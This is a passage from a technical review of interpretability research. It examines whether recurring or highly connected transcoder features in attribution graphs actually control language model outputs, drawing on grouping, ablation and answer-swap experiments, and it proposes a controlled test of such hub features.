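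Someone who replied had tried the researchers' preferred remedy, which is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately so that writing to nine layers counts as 9. In CLTs for Qwen-3 models, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, so the $\sqrt{N}$ discount may not be the main cause. Even without the discount, one active feature that writes to many layers can still incur a smaller penalty than several active features, because of the tanh.

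### Counting roles instead of features

If different features play the same role on different prompts, researchers can count how often the role recurs instead of counting each feature. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes by hand, after finding that no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Annotating one graph this way can take one to two hours, so it is impractical for hundreds of prompts.

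Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for the task. The model writes a short description of each feature and then sorts the descriptions into named groups, for about five cents per heavily pruned graph. They tested it on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, using per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. Half of the prompts required Gemma to work out a US state and half a country.

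The method found a group for the correct state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs, and two of the other three contained suitable features that it missed. Each state was the intermediate step on only one prompt, so a feature specific to Texas might have a presence rate of around 1%, while the role of "the place whose capital the question asks for" has a rate of at least 97%. A group counted only if its name matched the right place, so vague labels can't explain this result. GPT-5 mini saw the prompt and the likely answers, so it could have guessed some names, but switching off the groups usually made the correct answer less likely, as expected if the names were right.

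The result still depends on the units being grouped. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with the model's own MLP neurons, GPT-5 mini placed only 21.6% of them in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On a prompt about Burlington, GPT-5 mini found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, also trace neurons, which avoids the choice of dictionary altogether. They group the neurons by what they do across a whole set of prompts, before any language model describes them. For each prompt, they record how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the similarities between two neurons' input and output records on prompt $c$, with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is

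$$S = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c + q_c}$$

where $C$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons. The fraction is high only when both similarities are high, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions stay apart.

The researchers applied this to questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and divided the neurons into 64 clusters. On the Dallas prompt, switching off a "Dallas Texas" cluster cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Switching off a cluster for the first token of a capital's name changed the top answer to "Texas".

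Each cluster contains the same neurons on every prompt, so its recurrence doesn't depend on how a language model words a label. However, two neurons that never appear in the same graph have a similarity of zero. A "Texas" neuron and a "California" neuron could have the same function and still end up in different clusters, unless other neurons are similar to both. The method therefore tends to miss the kind of shared role that Patel and colleagues found.

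The clustering isn't well suited to finding hubs either. Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand and preferred methods that make clusters of similar sizes, which could split up a large, dominant group. The clusters also aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are distinct, was 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16.

### Broad labels can create recurrence

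A group can recur just because it is large. If a group has $k$ features, each with a presence rate of $p$, and they appear independently, the chance that a graph contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each feature appears in 5% of graphs, at least one member of a group of 20 appears in 64% of graphs, and at least one member of a group of 60 appears in 95%, even if the features in each group have nothing in common.

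This matters for *Risk and Refusal*, in which Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that recur when small models respond to people disclosing suicidal thoughts. They used transcoders to trace up to ten distinctive words in each of 20 responses, and pooled the 100 most influential features per response. GPT-5 mini then drew up a list of concepts for each model and assigned the features to them, leaving out any features that didn't fit.

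The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from their totals. It assumes that each of a model's concepts has the same number of features and that the features are distributed randomly across the responses.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Features found in at least two responses | 109 | 91 | 123 |
| Concepts | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Concepts found in at least two responses | 20 | 19 | 20 |
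| Concepts found in every response | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected in every response by chance | 17 | 14 | 17 |

Almost every concept recurs, but random groups of features would recur even more often. Gemma's concepts have about 20 features each, and a random group of that size would be absent from any particular response only about 3% of the time. The real concepts may recur less often than random groups because some have few features or are specific to particular responses. Finding a concept in most of the responses is therefore not evidence that the model reuses it. The instructions to GPT-5 mini also favoured concepts that recur across responses.

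The exact features are better evidence. The pooled total of 571 for Gemma seems to count a feature once for each response that contains it. If so, there are at most 462 different features, and the 109 that recur make up at least 24% of them. The same calculation gives at least 17% for Llama and 26% for Qwen. All the responses were on the same subject, so these figures are weak evidence about recurrence across unrelated prompts. The Qwen figure is also indirect, because Goel and colleagues traced its responses through a different model, Qwen3-1.7B.

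Labelling instructions can create or remove a hub. Goel and colleagues describe grammatical and connecting words as the most prominent hub in Gemma's concept graph. They adapted Patel and colleagues' method, whose original instructions discard nearly all grammatical groups. With those instructions, the hub would probably have disappeared. The number of features in a concept also matters, because the weight between two concepts is the sum of all the edges between their features. If typical edges are equally strong, a concept with 60 features will have about three times the total outgoing weight of one with 20.

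Checking that a group is coherent doesn't solve this. Patel and colleagues gave a language model only a group's description and tested whether it could pick out the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 93% of the time for groups made by GPT-5 mini and 67% for groups made by people. But the nine wrong options were ungrouped features, and when GPT-5 mini sorts every feature, the only ones left ungrouped are those it classes as irrelevant. This probably makes the test easier. The score was 81% when GPT-5 mini sorted only the 50 most influential features.

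Groups can also be coherent and still reveal nothing about how the model works. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the arithmetic. About two-thirds were named only after tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign". In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the same test. A "plus sign" group could appear in every addition graph without explaining any of the answers.

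Role counts need the same controls as feature counts, and the random groups used for comparison should be the same size as the real ones. Patel and colleagues have already traced and labelled 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia to search for unusual graphs. Counting both features and labels across those graphs would give the first presence rates for a wide range of subjects. The rates would not represent all text, because the prompts exclude those where the next token is punctuation, a very common word or a token to which the model assigns more than 80% probability.

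## Do recurring or highly connected features control what the model does?

A feature can appear in every graph, or have hundreds of edges, and still make little difference to the model's output. Researchers have to change the feature in the original model to find out whether it matters. The experiments so far suggest that influence predicts fairly well how much the output will change when researchers remove a feature, but not which features determine a particular answer. No published experiment seems to have tested hubs across a wide range of prompts.

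### Why direct edges are easy to confirm

Ablation means setting a feature's activation to zero. Steering means multiplying the activation by a nonzero factor or switching on an inactive feature. A factor of −1, for example, reverses the feature's contribution.

Cross-layer features are harder to intervene on because they can write to several layers. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, part of the change at layer 3 in the original model may result from the change at layer 2. Adding the feature's output at both layers would then count some of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers. Later layers then respond normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen.

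Under these conditions, a direct edge is almost bound to pass the test. If researchers multiply the source's activation by $M$, the target's input changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M - 1)\, A_{s \to t}$$

Ablating a "Texas" feature with an edge of 2 to "say Austin" reduces the input to "say Austin" by 2. This match with the graph's edge is guaranteed if the range of altered layers extends to the layer where "say Austin" reads its input, because the experiment uses the same vectors and the same frozen attention as the graph.

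A test of whether a feature controls the output has to measure later effects, such as whether the drop in the "say Austin" feature lowers the probability of "Austin". Tests could confirm all 100 outgoing edges of a hub even if none of its targets affected the output.

### How well graphs predict the effects

To test influence more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports ranking features by influence, because it shows that the indirect paths contain useful information.

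They also measured how ablating each feature changed later features. The Spearman rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. But influence includes direct edges, which are almost certain to be right, so the correlation could be lower for longer paths alone.

Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on their image generator with per-layer transcoders. They compared predicted and actual effects for 870 ordered pairs of features per graph and reported similar accuracy.

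When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 one layer later. The differences grew substantially over further layers. The responses diverged more in size than in direction, possibly because the replacement model freezes its normalisation factors.

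The graph is least reliable for features whose effects have to pass through many layers. Early features therefore need the most checking, and they also tend to be the hubs with the highest out-degrees.

An intervention's effect also depends on its strength. In the acronym graph, multiplying the single feature in the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues often needed such exaggerated values, probably because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. A comparison between hubs and other features would have to use the same strength for both.

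### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested whether groups of features could replace one answer with another. They used the same Gemma-2-2B graphs and four kinds of question as in their overlap comparison.

To group the features, the researchers ran about five short test prompts for each graph and recorded where each feature was most active. They labelled one layer-20 feature "say capital" because in the test prompts it always peaked just before "capital", whether on "is", "the" or "as". In the original prompt it peaked on "is", so from that prompt alone it might have been a feature for that word. They then grouped it with other features that had the same role and name.

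For each swap, they suppressed the groups for one entity and amplified those for another. For example, suppressing Indiana's groups and amplifying Minnesota's changed the model's answer from "Indianapolis" to the start of "St. Paul". By default, they multiplied the suppressed features by −2 and the amplified ones by 20. They let attention change, which makes this a harder test than the frozen-attention experiments.

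They compared the groups with two controls:

- **Influential features.** These were the highest-ranked features in each graph, taken in order until their total influence matched that of the labelled features.
- **Random features.** These sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled sets, but came from outside all the relevant groups.

A swap counted as a success if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation, and some partial matches also counted. All the results below include a search for a better amplification strength when the default failed.

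| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups, best of seven combinations | Labelled groups, all used together | Influential features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Book authors | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The first results column counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations worked. For state capitals, the combinations used the city, state and capital groups singly, in pairs or all together. The influential features had only one combination, so the second column is a closer comparison. There, the advantage of the labelled groups falls from about 17 times to 10 times for states, and from about 18 times to under four times for books. For painters, the difference is small, and the influential-feature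 figure covers only 56 of the 90 pairs.

The 0.7% success rate for random features is probably too low. Birardi and Paulo also report that individual random sets succeeded in 4.6% of 7,350 attempts at the default strength. Taking the best of three sets for each pair can't lower that rate, so unless the two figures were scored differently, the best-of-three rate should be between 4.6% and 14%, even before the search for a better strength. Either way, the labelled groups did much better than the random features.

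### What the swaps show about influence

High influence alone doesn't show which features determine the answer. The clearest evidence comes from swap experiments meant to make the model give Austin as the capital of 49 other states. Hand-picked groups of features from the Dallas graph worked for 38 states, with an average of four features amplified at a time. The 100 most influential features worked for only six states, despite having about ten times as much combined influence.

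There were again seven combinations of the hand-picked groups to choose from. They succeeded in 26% of attempts, compared with 12% for the 100 influential features, which is still a notable difference for a set one twenty-fifth of the size. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the hand-picked features, none of the swaps worked.

However, the influential features included many of the right ones. About 90% of the top 21 in the Dallas graph belonged to a labelled group. In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo kept the influential features' labels and used them to try different combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without the labels.

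The ranking seems to mix features that help the swap with others that hinder it. Amplifying the state and capital groups worked on 43.6% of pairs at the default strength, but adding the city groups reduced this to about 31%. For books, adding the character's features to those for the book and author cut the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Features for the name in the question can be influential, but amplifying them may make the model repeat the name instead of giving the answer.

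Birardi and Paulo offer two explanations for the weak results of the influential features. The labelled sets contained more features for the same total influence, so the model may need some low-influence features to produce the answer. Alternatively, the most influential features may have strong effects that aren't specific to the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

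It also can't show that generic features are unimportant. A "say a capital" feature supports both Austin and Sacramento, so changing one answer to the other doesn't require changing it, but the model might still need it to name any capital. The same applies to the other features that the Dallas and Oakland graphs share, which account for more than half of the influence in each.

Ablation is the more obvious test for such features, but it needs controls because disrupting enough features will often change an answer, whatever those features represent. Random sets of features removed the original answer in 83% of state swaps, close to the 93% for labelled groups. In the other three domains, random sets removed it more often than labelled groups did.

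### Features that are necessary but not specific

Mao and colleagues came closest to testing whether recurring features are necessary. For each of their three memory operations, they ablated the ten most recurrent features on held-out prompts. As a control, they ablated random active features from the same layers and token position. The table shows the difference between the two average changes in the probability of the expected token.

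| Qwen-3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Recurrence alone did not make a feature important. In the smallest model, some features ranked among the 20 most influential in all 200 Write graphs, yet ablating the top ten had no detectable effect. Each may have contributed little to the total influence, or their positive and negative effects may have cancelled out.

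In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the recurring features did affect the output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ablating the layer-34 "hub" lowered the probability of the answer on Read prompts about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature from the same layer. But the random features were not matched for activation or influence. The recurring features had also been selected for influence, so the experiment doesn't show that recurrence itself adds to a feature's effect.

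Mao and colleagues then copied the activations of ten hub features from one Read prompt to an unrelated one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this changed 110 of 200 predictions, while copying control features changed none. The model never switched to the other prompt's answer. These features therefore affect whether the model can answer without containing the answer itself.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, copying the hub's activations changed none of the 200 predictions, although ablating the recurring features was very damaging. This may be because these features do much the same thing on every prompt. The model would then depend on them being active, but they wouldn't affect which answer it gives.

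*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) contains a more extreme example, although it splits up a model's weights instead of using transcoders. It traces how a model predicts the symbol ">". Ablating all but one of the graph's output components in the layer-3 attention lowered the symbol's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Ablating the remaining component, which has strong connections to many later nodes, essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the normal size of the model's activations rather than doing anything sophisticated. So the component may work more like a constant, even though its connections and the effect of ablating it make it look like a hub.

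Features can also be specific but not necessary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 features that each favour a particular name, using prompts where the model has to name the person receiving something. Ablating one feature weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name and had almost no effect on prompts about other people. The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen features ablated at once, presumably because other parts of the model also carry the information.

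The effect of removing features can also depend on how it is measured. Ablating ten Write features affected the next token most in the 4-billion-parameter model. But when Mao and colleagues removed the features carrying 80% of the Write and Read attribution from the full memory system, that model's recall of facts fell only from 84% to 79%. Recall fell from 90% to 24% in the 8-billion-parameter model and rose from 92% to 97% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

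### The missing experiment

The best evidence from varied text concerns whole model components rather than features. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) summed the strength of each component's connections to later attention heads and MLPs across 1,000 sentences, then blocked those connections and measured how much worse the model predicted other text. Among components in the same layer, the correlation between connection strength and damage to predictions was 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Summed edge weight might therefore predict the importance of features too, but nobody seems to have checked this for hubs in attribution graphs.

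A direct test could start with 300 passages on unrelated subjects. Researchers would use half of them to find features that recur and have far more outgoing weight than their peers, then ablate those features on the other half. To tell whether recurrence or connectivity caused an effect, they would also need to ablate recurring features with ordinary connections and hubs that appear on only a few prompts.

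Each hub would need several controls from the same passage, matched for decoder length as well as for layer, position and activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows the value of matching decoder length. It paired features that attract attention from later tokens with ordinary features of equal decoder length. Ablating the attention-attracting features typically changed attention 9 to 37 times as much as ablating their partners.

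With five controls per hub, the average effect would be

$$E = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[D_p(\text{hub}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} D_p(\text{control}_j)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of test passages where the hub is active, and $D_p$ is the change in next-token probabilities after an ablation, measured by KL divergence. A positive $E$ would mean that ablating hubs changes the model's predictions more than ablating similar features with fewer connections. Repeating the comparison with controls that have equal influence would show whether connectivity predicts anything that influence doesn't.

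The experiment should include a few variations:

- **Replacing activations as well as removing them.** If setting a hub to zero is damaging but giving it a value from another passage is harmless, the hub probably acts like a constant.
- **Running with attention frozen and free.** The difference would show how much of the hub's effect depends on where the model attends.
- **Ablating groups as well as single features.** The GPT-2 name features show that other features can make up for a loss. The control groups should be the same size.
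- **Measuring more than the next token.** Palit and colleagues found features that changed a probe's score without changing the next word, and a hub could behave in the same way.

This would be practical, since testing ten hubs and 50 controls on 150 passages, with two kinds of intervention and two treatments of attention, takes at most 36,000 runs, fewer than the 44,596 in Birardi and Paulo's dataset. Inhibiting the always-active bias features in the model with a hidden goal changed its answers, so some recurring features do affect what a model does, but only a broader test can show whether this is typical.

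### Hubs in the brain

Even a positive result would not make these features equivalent to the brain's "connective core". *Graph measures in task-based fMRI* describes Shanahan's hypothesis that this core is a small set of highly connected brain regions that integrates information, guides communication between other regions and helps form the temporary coalitions that determine behaviour. *Lateral frontoparietal effective connectivity differentiates and predicts state of consciousness* describes a related theory, the global neuronal workspace, which also depends on fast two-way connections and on feedback that spreads information back through the network. An attribution graph has no feedback and covers a single output. A feature with many inputs and outputs might combine information and make it widely available, but it might also send the same signal on every prompt. In the brain, too, having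 many connections is not enough to identify a global workspace, which Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, define by what it does and distinguish from the brain's many anatomical hubs. To show something similar in a language model, researchers would have to find a feature that combines different information on different prompts and show that many later processes use the result. They would probably also need to follow it over several tokens, since a language model's output can affect its earlier layers only by becoming part of the next input.
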